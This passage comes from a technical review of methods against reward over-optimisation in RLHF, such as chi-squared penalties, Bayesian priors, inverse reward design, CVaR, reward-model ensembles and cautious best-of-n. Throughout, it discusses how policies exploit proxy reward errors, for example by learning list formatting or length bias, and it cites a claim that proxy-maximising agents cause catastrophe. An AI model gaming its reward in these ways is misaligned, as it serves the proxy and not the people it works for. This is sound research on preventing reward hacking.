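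In this setting, the width is large when a policy's features differ from the reference point in a direction that rarely varied between the two answers in a pair. For example, if the two answers were always the same length, the rule won't move towards longer answers unless something else favours them.

These calculations are impractical for the full set of reward functions that a large network can represent. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) get a similar guarantee with a small change to Direct Preference Optimization. They replace the usual implicit reward, log L, with L + log L, which corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. If a response's reward is 10β above that of an ordinary response whose probability hasn't changed, its probability rises about 22,000-fold under the KL penalty but only about 9-fold under the combined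 penalty.

The error bound grows with the square root of C/n, where C is 1 + χ² for the good policy π*. Good coverage therefore means the reference already gives π*'s responses reasonably often. The bound also grows quickly with the range of possible rewards.

Zhihan Liu, Miao Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, show that a common training recipe already contains a worst-case rule. Many developers add a supervised loss to preference training, so that the policy keeps a high probability of giving trusted responses. Suppose an adversary picks a reward function r, paying a price if it fits the comparisons badly, and the policy maximises its improvement over a baseline minus β times its KL divergence from the reference. The policy's best reply follows the exponential formula for a KL penalty, which rearranges to

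r = β·log L + a constant for each prompt.

Substituting this for r cancels the constants, because the objective involves only improvement over the baseline. The improvement term becomes β times the ordinary supervised loss, which is the average of −log π over the baseline's responses, plus a part that doesn't depend on r. Under conditions that allow the maximum and minimum to be swapped, solving the game is then the same as minimising the preference loss plus the supervised loss. The supervised term represents the adversary's preference for rewards that score the baseline highly, and it adds very little computation. Pessimistic versions of best-of-n apply the same idea when choosing among finished responses.

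### Does this only imitate the reference policy?

A trainer who penalises every departure from the reference policy can still end up with a better policy. Policy F, for example, improves on S wherever the reward functions agree. In Laidlaw's experiments, the chi-squared penalty on visits closed part of the gap between the reference policy and one trained on the true reward: 84% for traffic, 86% for glucose, but only 11% for the pandemic.

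The objection is stronger when the best behaviour is rare under the reference. If the reference gives an excellent response once in 10,000 times, a policy that always gives it has a √χ² of about 100. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the proxy gain would have to exceed 44 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement. If the reference never gives the response, no proxy gain is enough. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for any r between 0 and 1, there are tasks where their bound never rises above zero even though some policy beats the reference on both proxy and true reward, using only behaviour already seen in the reference. On those tasks, a trainer relying on the bound would keep the reference.

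The protection also depends on how good the reference policy is. In the three-function example, if E is the reference, the rule keeps E because F and H are both worse under R1. Laidlaw and colleagues can show that the final policy is close to the best possible, but only when the reference policy was already close to it.

One response is to update the reference policy each round. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2025) maximises the worst-case improvement over the previous round's policy, using an uncertainty set fitted to the comparisons so far. Before each round, the method picks a second policy that differs from the current one in ways the earlier comparisons barely cover, and collects a preference between one response from each. The new data allow further improvement, so the policy can end up far from where it started.

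Jia proves that, after K rounds with d reward features, total regret against the best policy grows roughly as κ·d·√K, so the average regret per round goes to zero as K grows. No method can do better than d·√K in general. The constant κ can be large, because it is hard to infer the size of a reward difference from near-unanimous choices. If rewards can differ by 5, κ is about 150.

These results assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. If it isn't, a round can make the policy worse without the trainer noticing, and the next round uses this worse policy as its reference.

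## Averaging over possible rewards, and rules between the average and the worst case

A trainer who has sound probabilities for the possible reward functions may not need a cautious rule. The trainer can update these probabilities on the feedback and choose the policy with the highest expected reward. If the probabilities are right, the updating already corrects for implausibly high scores. Sceptics reply that the probabilities will contain errors, which a strong optimiser will find. Rules between plain averaging and maximin suit trainers who only partly trust their probabilities.

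### The optimizer's curse and its correction

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named the disappointment that follows from choosing the highest of several noisy estimates, and worked out a way to correct for it. For three options that are all worth exactly 0, and estimates with a standard deviation of 1, the average disappointment is 0.85. With 30 options it is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their own figures gives 0.54 for three options whose true values are 1 apart, and 0.07 when they are 3 apart.

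The remedy is to state a prior distribution for the true values, describe how accurate the estimates are, and use Bayes' rule to turn each estimate into a posterior mean. The decision-maker then ranks the options by their posterior means. If the true values and the noise in the estimates are normally distributed and the prior mean is 0, the posterior mean is the estimate times the fraction that Gao and colleagues use, Var(worth) / (Var(worth) + Var(noise)).

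Suppose true worth has a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary response scores 1.5, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, and an unusual one scores 3, with a noise standard deviation of 2. The correction multiplies these scores by 0.8 and 0.2, giving posterior means of 1.2 and 0.6, so the ordinary response wins. If the noise were the same for both, the correction would shrink both scores by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. It therefore improves the choice only if the trainer knows where the reward model is less reliable.

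After the correction, selection no longer causes disappointment. An option's posterior mean is its average true worth given all the estimates, and the trainer's choice depends only on those estimates, so whichever option the trainer picks, its true worth equals its posterior mean on average.

The same calculation can handle the rare, large errors that make the true reward fall. Suppose that true worth and ordinary errors both have a standard deviation of 1, but that for one response in 1,000 the error has a standard deviation of 10. The posterior means then depend heavily on whether the trainer's prior includes these large errors:

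| Score | Estimated worth, large errors in the prior | Estimated worth, large errors left out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

A score of 6 is about as likely to come from a large error as from an ordinary one, and a score of 10 almost certainly comes from a large error. Among 10,000 responses, the highest score will be about 15. A trainer with the right prior instead picks a response that scores about 5 and gets a worth of a little over 2. A trainer whose prior leaves out the large errors picks the top response, expects a worth of more than 7 and gets about 0.2. Both trainers maximise expected worth, and only their priors differ. This is the strongest case for averaging, because it shows that averaging with the right prior prevents over-optimisation without any special rule.

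Some evidence suggests that a probabilistic reward model helps in practice. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models on 1,000 prompts, using best-of-n sampling with n up to 405. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave its chosen responses the highest scores of the three, but a separate gold model scored those responses lowest. The Bayesian model's choices had the highest gold scores. The Bayesian model also differs in structure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of representing uncertainty.

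### Armstrong's case for expected reward

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has argued in a series of posts that an agent maximising expected reward becomes cautious by itself if its designers include everything they know. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), an agent divides a budget of 1,000 among 1,005 variables, and spending x on a variable raises it to about √x. The agent knows that people care about 105 of the variables, but it can identify only five of them. If it maximises only those five, it spends 200 on each and nothing on the rest. If it maximises the expected mean of all 105, it also spends a little on each of the other 1,000.

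Armstrong then makes some of the uncertain variables 40 times as hard to raise, and the agent nearly ignores them. That seems wrong if human values are fragile, meaning that losing any one important thing ruins the outcome. Armstrong therefore changes the reward to the value of the lowest of the 105 variables that matter. With 40 such hard-to-raise variables, the chance that at least one of them matters is almost 99%, so the agent raises all 1,005. The agent still maximises an average over possible reward functions. It is cautious because each reward function takes a minimum, which represents a belief about what people value.

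Averaging gives no protection if the trainer considers errors in either direction equally likely. *All I know is Goodhart* (2019) writes the true reward as the proxy plus an error. If every possible error is as likely as its exact opposite, the errors cancel in the average and the agent maximises the proxy. But people who worry about over-optimisation usually believe that maximising the proxy yields less true reward than some default policy would.

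Suppose the default policy is worth 1, and an extreme policy has a proxy score of 5 and an error of either +6 or −6. The extreme policy is worth 5 on average, so the agent chooses it. If the trainer knows the extreme policy is worse than the default, only −6 is possible, and the extreme policy is worth −1. A commenter objected that the agent would then find another extreme policy with a similar score and unrelated errors. To prevent this, the trainer would need to know something about extreme policies in general.

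In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), Armstrong lists the conditions under which maximising expected reward should be safe:

- The agent averages over the reward functions instead of maximising the most probable one.
- The true reward function is among the possibilities, and its probability isn't unfairly low. A preference for simple reward functions would violate this if human values are complicated.
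- The reward functions are on comparable scales. Otherwise the agent puts its effort into whichever ones are easiest to increase.
- If the things people value have diminishing returns, the reward functions include them.

The post illustrates the last condition with a robot that can earn reward in a left-hand square under one reward function and in a right-hand square under another. If the two functions have probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, the robot goes left and stays there. With even slightly diminishing returns in each square, it keeps visiting both. Armstrong thinks the hardest condition to meet is the one on the true reward function's probability.

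Armstrong also argues against worst-case rules in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). In one example, a trillion trillion variables might be essential, but only one is. Averaging lets the agent risk one of them for a large enough benefit, whereas the minimum forbids any such risk. A trainer with a good reason to prefer the minimum can add that reason to the average as information about the rewards. Armstrong grants that people may be bad at writing down everything they know, in which case a cruder rule could be safer in practice.

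### Errors in the average

The main objection starts from a simple identity. A policy's value is linear in the reward function, so

sum of w(R)·V(π, R) = V(π, R̄),

where R̄ is the average reward function, using the same weights. The trainer who maximises expected reward over a million reward functions is therefore optimising a single function, R̄. Abram Demski (2019) asks in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* why this should be safe. If each of the reward functions is slightly wrong, their average is probably slightly wrong too. It may withstand more optimisation than any one of them, but a strong enough optimiser could still find its errors.

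The identity is harmless if the probabilities are right, because true reward then matches R̄ on average for every policy, including the one the optimiser picks. If they are wrong, R̄ is another flawed proxy. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows how easily this happens with an example. One box holds 50 coins and has an accurate label. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of these labels is 60. With a prior mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 5, the corrected estimate for the box labelled 60 is about 49, so the chooser correctly takes the box with 50. If the standard deviation is 10 instead, the estimate is 54, and the chooser takes a box with 45.

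A trainer can estimate a prior from past cases, as *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) does for collections of experiments, and let the amount of shrinkage vary between them. But an optimised policy tends to produce responses unlike the past cases. Demski makes a similar point about calibration, which means that estimates are right on average at each level. Calibration fixes errors the trainer has seen many times, but extreme scores are rare until the optimiser produces them.

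Checking the fitted model on ordinary data doesn't remove the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveyed studies that optimise a policy against a fitted model and then estimate the gain with a model. Researchers justified these estimates by the model's accuracy, stability or calibration, or by training a separate evaluation model on held-out data. The paper shows that none of this rules out spurious gains, even with data from a randomised trial. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) instead evaluates policies on real test outcomes, weighting each outcome by how much more often the new policy would produce it. This avoids the fitted model's errors, but it leaves few outcomes to weight if the new policy favours responses that are very rare in the test data.

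Demski also doubts that giving the true reward function a reasonable weight is enough. Suppose every reward function ranges from 0 to 1 and the true one has a weight of 40%. A policy worth 0 under the true function and 1 under all the others averages 0.6, so it beats a policy worth 1 under the true function and 0 under the others. Only a weight above one half guarantees the true function any influence. In practice, reward functions fitted to the same feedback should agree about many things, so the result needn't be this bad. Armstrong replies that the calculation also assumes that the true reward falls roughly in proportion to lost resources. If losing something essential causes a very steep fall, that loss has more effect on the average.

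*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the expected value of a proxy causes a catastrophe, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that, however little information the designers can provide, some proxy leads to better results than today's if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. This supports Demski's view that uncertainty about the reward justifies only a limited amount of optimisation.

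Much of this dispute is about the prior. If the true reward function is missing, or if the prior treats dangerous errors as nearly impossible, a worst-case rule over the same set of functions will miss them too. The choice of rule matters when the set includes the true function but the trainer doubts the weights. In the earlier example with E, H and S, a trainer who gives R3 a weight of 10% and still wants S, the maximin choice, must either distrust the 10% or believe that the outcome valued at −20 is worse than that. Armstrong would include both concerns in the average.

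But a more pessimistic prior doesn't always have the same effect as a cautious rule. Suppose the trainer raises the weight of R3 to 80%, so that expected value picks S too, and the optimiser then finds D, the policy of one-word answers. Expected value now switches to D, while maximin keeps S, because it scores each policy by the reward function that is worst for that policy. The trainer would have to revise the prior each time the optimiser found something new.

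### Inverse reward design

The two parts of the problem are easy to separate in the method from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). It treats a designer's written reward function as evidence about the intended reward, rather than as its definition. The designer had particular situations in mind, so the written reward is informative about those situations but provides little information about others.

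Let φ be the average features of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. If the intended reward has weights w, the method assumes that the designer writes this reward with a probability proportional to

e^(c·w·φ),

where c measures how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every possible w. The exact calculation requires the behaviour that every alternative written reward would have produced, so the team approximates it. One approximation samples some alternatives. The other treats the written reward as c demonstrations of good behaviour in the training environment, and infers the weights from them.

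Suppose a designer who never thinks about lava writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry in φ is 0 and the lava weight has no effect on the formula. The weight's posterior is therefore the same as its prior. If −1, 0 and 1 are equally likely under the prior, the average weight is 0.

Now the robot can reach its target in 4 steps by crossing one square of lava, or in 8 steps by going round, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. On average, crossing is worth −0.4 and going round −0.8, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives through the lava. In the worst case, crossing is worth −1.4, so a robot using maximin goes round. The robot that maximises expected reward would also go round if its prior gave unfamiliar terrain an average weight of −0.5, because crossing would then average −0.9. A cautious rule and a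 better prior both solve this problem, but both require first recognising that the lava weight is unknown.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid world. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. The researchers compared a robot that followed the written reward literally with one that inferred a posterior and planned for the worst of a sample of reward functions. They measured the share of runs in which each robot entered lava.

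In the simplest version, the robot had a sensor reading for each type of terrain, including lava. In another, two sensors agreed during training, but in the test maps one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. In both versions, the cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one. With two sensors, it preferred targets that both recognised, because the written reward gave no reason to trust one sensor over the other.

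In the harder versions, the robot received noisy 50-dimensional observations of each terrain type instead of a lava reading, and the team fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The cautious robot still avoided lava about as well as before. When the robot first had to classify each square as one of those three types, all the methods did much worse, because some lava squares looked like targets and the classification had discarded the signs that they were unfamiliar.

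Like any maximin rule, the worst-case planner needed a zero point. The team tried giving the starting state a value of 0 under every reward function, comparing each route with the other available routes, and comparing each route with average behaviour in training. The comparison with training worked best, and it makes the planner a version of the baseline-relative rule. The planner also did better when it took the worst reward function separately at each step. If a route crosses several unfamiliar terrains, finding the worst case for the whole route requires a single sampled function that is bad for all of them, whereas the step-by-step version needs only one bad function for each terrain. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, lists similar options for planning.

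A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also miss good things it didn't expect, such as a pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer about unfamiliar things. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the intended reward. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, a weighted sum of these would probably not match what the designer wanted, and the posterior could put high probability on the wrong rewards.

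### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. A share of 100% gives the ordinary average, and a very small share gives the minimum. With weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 on R1, R2 and R3, the worst 20% of cases for E are made up of 10% from R3, where its value is −20, and 10% from R2, where its value is 9, so the average is −5.5. The averages for H and S are 4 and 3, so CVaR picks H. It picks S for shares below about 13%, H from there to about 83%, and E above that.

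CVaR can also be seen as protection against errors in the weights. For a share t, CVaR is the lowest expected value over all sets of weights that give no reward function more than 1/t times its original weight. At 20%, R3's weight can rise from 10% to as much as 50%, and E is worth −5.5 if R1 has no weight and R2 and R3 have half each. This protection covers a reward function whose weight should have been up to five times higher, but not one that the trainer gave zero weight.

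Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, showed how to find the best policy under this rule when the reward is uncertain. They use the fact that the CVaR of a quantity X is the largest value, over all numbers σ, of

σ − (average of max(0, σ − X)) / t.

The best σ is the boundary of the worst share, called the value at risk. Writing CVaR in terms of σ turns the problem into a linear program over visitation frequencies, which a laptop can solve in a few hundred seconds for thousands of states. Value at risk is NP-hard to optimise and ignores how bad the cases beyond the boundary are. Brown and colleagues maximise λ times the average plus (1 − λ) times CVaR, so the trainer chooses both the size of the worst share and λ.

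Their first test was deciding when to replace parts in ageing machines. Doing nothing was cheaper on average but had a small chance of very high costs, which grew with the machine's age. With 2,000 sampled reward functions and a share of 1%, the policy for λ = 1 never replaced anything. The policy for λ = 0 sometimes replaced parts in the second and third of four stages of ageing and always did so in the last. Intermediate values of λ lowered the average reward slightly but greatly improved results in the worst 1% of cases.

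In the second test, which used a share of 5%, a demonstrator crossed white squares and avoided red ones, but never showed what to do from a corner where the shortest route went through red. The λ = 1 policy took the red shortcut. The λ = 0 policy avoided red completely when the team measured each reward relative to the demonstrator's. When they used absolute rewards, it crossed one red square, because some of the sampled functions penalised white squares heavily too. This difference again comes from the choice of zero point.

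Brown and colleagues report better average reward and better worst cases than two earlier methods, one that averages over possible rewards and one based on maximin. They measured both over the same sampled reward functions that their method had optimised. The results therefore show that the trade-off works when the posterior is right, but not how well the policies would do if it were wrong.

Language-model trainers also use CVaR, but usually to raise the average score of a policy's lowest-scoring responses under a single reward model. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this approach, called risk-averse RLHF. It can reduce the number of bad responses to which the reward model gives low scores. It does little about over-optimisation, because the responses that the reward model overrates aren't among the lowest-scoring.

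### A single formula from the mean to the minimum

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive another family of intermediate rules. Suppose the trainer has several possible scores r for a response, with probabilities p. An imagined adversary may replace p with any other distribution q, but pays β times the KL divergence of q from p. The cautious score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

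minimum over q of (average of r under q + β·KL(q, p)).

To find it, let Z be the average of e^(−r/β) under p, and let q* be the distribution proportional to p·e^(−r/β), which puts extra weight on low scores. Substituting q* into the definition of KL divergence shows that the adversary's total always equals

β·KL(q, q*) − β·log Z.

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions agree, so the adversary's best choice is q*. The cautious score is therefore

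−β·log(average of e^(−r/β)).

When β is very large, the penalty for changing the weights keeps the adversary from moving them, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches 0, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, and the formula gives the minimum. If the possible scores are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the formula is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is an approximation for other distributions. Trainers who use ensembles already apply all three rules: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

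Take ten reward models, of which eight score a response at 2 and two score it at −4. The mean is 0.8, the minimum is −4 and the variance is 5.76:

| β | Exact formula | Variance approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| 2 | −1.14 | −0.64 |
| 1 | −2.40 | −2.08 |
| 0.5 | −3.20 | −4.96 |
| 0.1 | −3.84 | −28.0 |

At β = 1, the adversary raises the combined weight of the two critical models from 20% to 99%. The variance approximation isn't cautious enough at β = 1 or 2, because it doesn't account for the disagreement being all on the low side. At β = 0.5 it is too cautious, falling below the score of every model in the ensemble, which no reweighting of the models could produce. Dividing by nine instead of ten when estimating the variance, as Hahami and colleagues do, lowers the approximation at β = 0.5 to −5.6.

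In the basic version of the method, this β is also the strength of the policy's KL penalty. Weakening the penalty to let the policy move further therefore increases the pessimism about uncertain responses. Hahami and colleagues use the same value for simplicity and note that the two could differ.

A different probabilistic argument gives the opposite result. If the trainer treats e^(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and averages over the uncertainty, the score becomes β·log(average of e^(r/β)). For the same ten models at β = 1, that is 1.78, well above the mean. This score rewards the policy for finding responses the models disagree on, so not every Bayesian treatment of an uncertain reward is cautious.

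Like maximin, the cautious formula needs a common zero point, which the trainer can set by subtracting each model's average score on the reference policy's responses. The formula also applies to each response separately, so the adversary can weight the models differently for each one. This is more pessimistic than judging the whole policy by one set of weights, as Brown and colleagues do.

Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance approximation as the default for small ensembles, because a few models give poor estimates of anything more detailed than the variance. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five models. They suggest CVaR instead for heavy-tailed distributions. They report no experiments, so it remains untested whether their formula protects a policy better than a tuned variance penalty does.

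## Experiments with ensembles and cautious selection

Experiments on language models often use an ensemble as a stand-in for the uncertainty set. The trainer fits several reward models to the same comparisons with different random seeds, scores each response with all of them, and combines the scores into one number. Three rules are common:

- Mean: the average of the scores.
- Minimum: the lowest of the scores.
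- Variance penalty: the average minus λ times the variance of the scores.

One ensemble member that badly overrates a response can pull up the mean, so the mean isn't a cautious rule. The minimum and the variance penalty both lower a response's score when the members disagree. All three rules are cases of the formula Hahami and colleagues derive.

Taking the minimum for each response is more cautious than applying maximin to whole policies. Suppose one ensemble member scores responses A and B at 4 and 0, another scores them at 0 and 4, and both score response C at 1. A 50:50 mixture of A and B has an average score of 2 under both members, so maximin over policies selects the mixture. But A and B each have a minimum score of 0, so maximising the minimum for each response selects C.

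### Ensembles against a gold reward model

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the three rules with the proxy-and-gold design of Gao and colleagues. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members, which differed only in the starting values of their final layer and the order of their training data. Because human annotators often disagree, the team also ran a version with 25% of the gold model's labels reversed.

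The experiments used best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500. With 44-million-parameter proxies, every ensemble rule ended with a higher gold score than the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. As n increased, the gold score never fell when the ensemble used the minimum or a variance penalty, but it did fall with the mean when the labels were noisy.

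These percentages are hard to interpret because a gold score has no natural zero point. The win rates look more modest. With noisy labels, the ensembles' choices beat a single model's on about 58% of prompts under all three rules. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the figure rose to 72% for the mean and 74% for the variance penalty. In best-of-n, most of the benefit therefore came from having several reward models rather than from combining their scores cautiously.

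Caution mattered more in reinforcement learning. With the smallest proxies and noisy labels, the mean won only 51% of comparisons with single models, while the minimum won 58% and the variance penalty 59%. On their own, the two cautious rules only reduced the decline in gold score, but adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large to prevent a decline, and the final policy was clearly worse. In one longer test of 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, the ensembles with a small KL penalty remained stable.

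Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the ensemble members disagreed about the policy's responses. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean score, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty. This supports the usual explanation that the penalty works by keeping the policy away from responses that only some members overrate.

Ensembles of four members did about as well as ensembles of five, though ensembles of three did noticeably worse, and a wide range of λ worked. Picking the single model that did best on held-out data would not have avoided over-optimisation. The member with the highest validation loss did not over-optimise in best-of-n, while some with lower losses did.

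### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can only detect errors on which its members differ. Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, the average of five members has a typical error of 0.45, and the members' scores have a standard deviation of 1, which is a clear warning. If the members share 80% of the variance, the average has a typical error of 0.92, but the scores have a standard deviation of only 0.45, so the ensemble is less accurate but looks more certain. If all the members make the same error, it changes the mean and the minimum equally and adds nothing to the variance of their scores.

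Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined how much reward models differ. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times on human preference data, again changing only the seed. This produced 25 reward models per task and size, from which they built two kinds of five-member ensemble, one whose members had different pretraining seeds and one whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds.

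The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons but disagreed about responses that optimisation had selected. On Reddit summarisation, one 3-billion-parameter model gave an average score of 2.88 to the summaries it scored highest out of 64. Models with the same pretraining gave those summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Two models with different pretraining picked the same summary only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two that shared their pretraining. Varying the fine-tuning seed therefore captures only part of the uncertainty, but most ensembles vary only the seed because pretraining is expensive.

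In Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-64 experiments with the largest reward models, the chosen summary beat the starting policy's 90.0% of the time for the ensemble with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% for the one with different fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for a single model. The ensemble figures are for the mean score, which did at least as well as the cautious rules in most of their tests. The minimum generally did worse. Hahami and colleagues point out that it uses only the lowest score, which is wasteful if the ensemble is small or its members are similar.

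In reinforcement learning, quality clearly fell. The next table gives results for a dialogue task with the smallest reward models, scored by a much larger reward model. A weaker KL penalty means more optimisation:

| KL penalty | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
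| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

Varying the pretraining delayed and reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. The cautious rule in the last column did worse than the plain mean over the same members. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, both kinds of ensemble kept improving even at a penalty of 0.01, while the single model had begun to decline.

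The team then looked at how training had changed the policies' outputs. In the dialogue task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and people did not particularly prefer them. After training against the ensemble, about half the policy's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. In a third task, where the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer mistakes. Training against individual members produced the same changes, so taking the minimum would not have prevented them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models differ usefully on borderline cases but extrapolate in the same direction far from their training data.

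Shared errors also help explain why these results are less favourable than those of Coste and colleagues, who trained their proxies on a gold model's labels. If a gold model has the same bias towards long answers as a human annotator, longer answers raise the gold score and count as an improvement in the experiment.

Taking the minimum or variance of ensemble members' scores requires those scores to share a zero point, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that pulls the two scores in each compared pair towards a sum of zero. Large ensembles also take a lot of compute to run. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by giving one reward model three separate final layers, and reports that this did about as well as three full reward models when each was used to train a 1.3-billion-parameter policy. But the three final layers share everything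 beneath them, so they should be even more prone to shared errors than members with the same pretraining. The test also relied, again, on a gold model.

### Best-of-n without the decline

Best-of-n makes over-optimisation easy to study, because its strength is simply n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out when increasing n starts to do harm. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. As before, let C be 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of a good policy π* from the reference. Leaving out constants, the shortfall of best-of-n from π* is at most

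C·log(1/ε)/n + ε·√n.

The first term falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second term grows because best-of-n can multiply any response's probability by up to n. It can therefore multiply the average squared error by up to n, and the root-mean-square error by up to √n. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n does get worse at about this rate in some cases.

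Even with the ideal n, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-n shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), whereas that of the best possible method shrinks in proportion to ε. A reward model with errors 100 times smaller would then reduce the shortfall of best-of-n only about 22-fold.

The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose applies the chi-squared penalty when choosing a response, without retraining the policy. It gives each response its reference probability times

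max(0, score − λ) / β,

where β sets the strength of the penalty and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Responses that score below λ get a probability of zero. Above λ, the probability ratio grows only in proportion to the score, whereas a KL penalty makes it grow exponentially.

Suppose the reference policy gives a good response (score 0.9) 10% of the time, a bad response with an inflated score of 1 one time in 10,000, and an ordinary response (score 0.5) otherwise. Best-of-50 returns the good response about 99% of the time, but best-of-10,000 returns the bad one 63% of the time. With β = 0.04, λ is about 0.5, and the cautious method returns the good response 99.9% of the time and the bad one about 0.1% of the time.

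To sample from this distribution, the method estimates λ from a batch of candidates, then accepts or rejects candidates one by one, with an acceptance probability proportional to the candidate's score minus λ. It returns the first candidate it accepts. In the example, it always accepts the bad response, accepts the good one 80% of the time and never accepts an ordinary one. It needs about 12 candidates on average. A larger budget makes the estimate of λ more accurate without making the bad response more likely.

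With β set to ε/√C, the shortfall is at most about √C·ε, which is within a constant factor of the best guarantee any method can give. For any fixed β, the guarantee holds once n is large enough. It assumes that the average squared error on the reference policy's responses is small. The trainer would also need to know ε and C to choose the ideal β. A β that is far too small removes the protection. In the example, the method always gives the bad response if β is below 0.00001.

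Huang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and science questions, where they could check the answers. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy, a small model called Phi-3-Mini, with n = 8,192:

| Reward model | School maths, best-of-n | School maths, cautious | Harder maths, best-of-n | Harder maths, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
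| Gemma, 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The cautious method helped most clearly with the weakest reward model on school maths, where best-of-n made the answers worse than no selection at all. Many of the other differences were within the margin of error, even though the cautious method used the best β for each case. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to optimal when every answer is simply right or wrong. Such tests may therefore understate the cautious method's value for tasks with finer differences in quality.

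### Penalising unfamiliar responses

The chi-squared penalty depends only on how far the response probabilities move, so it restricts a rare response even when the reward model scores it correctly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, find this too conservative. They instead lower the scores of individual responses that look unfamiliar, then pick the highest-scoring response as usual.

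To measure unfamiliarity, they train a small network on ordinary responses from the policy to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts well on similar responses and badly on unusual ones, so they use its error as the penalty. They adapt the idea from curiosity methods in reinforcement learning, which reward an agent for reaching states where such predictions fail instead of penalising it.

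Yu and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the policy, the OASST reward model and up to 512 candidates. They trained the predictor only on school maths problems (GSM8K), then also tested it on harder maths (MATH-500) and on a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512:

| Score used for selection | GSM8K, best / 512 | MATH-500, best / 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best / 512 |
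|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

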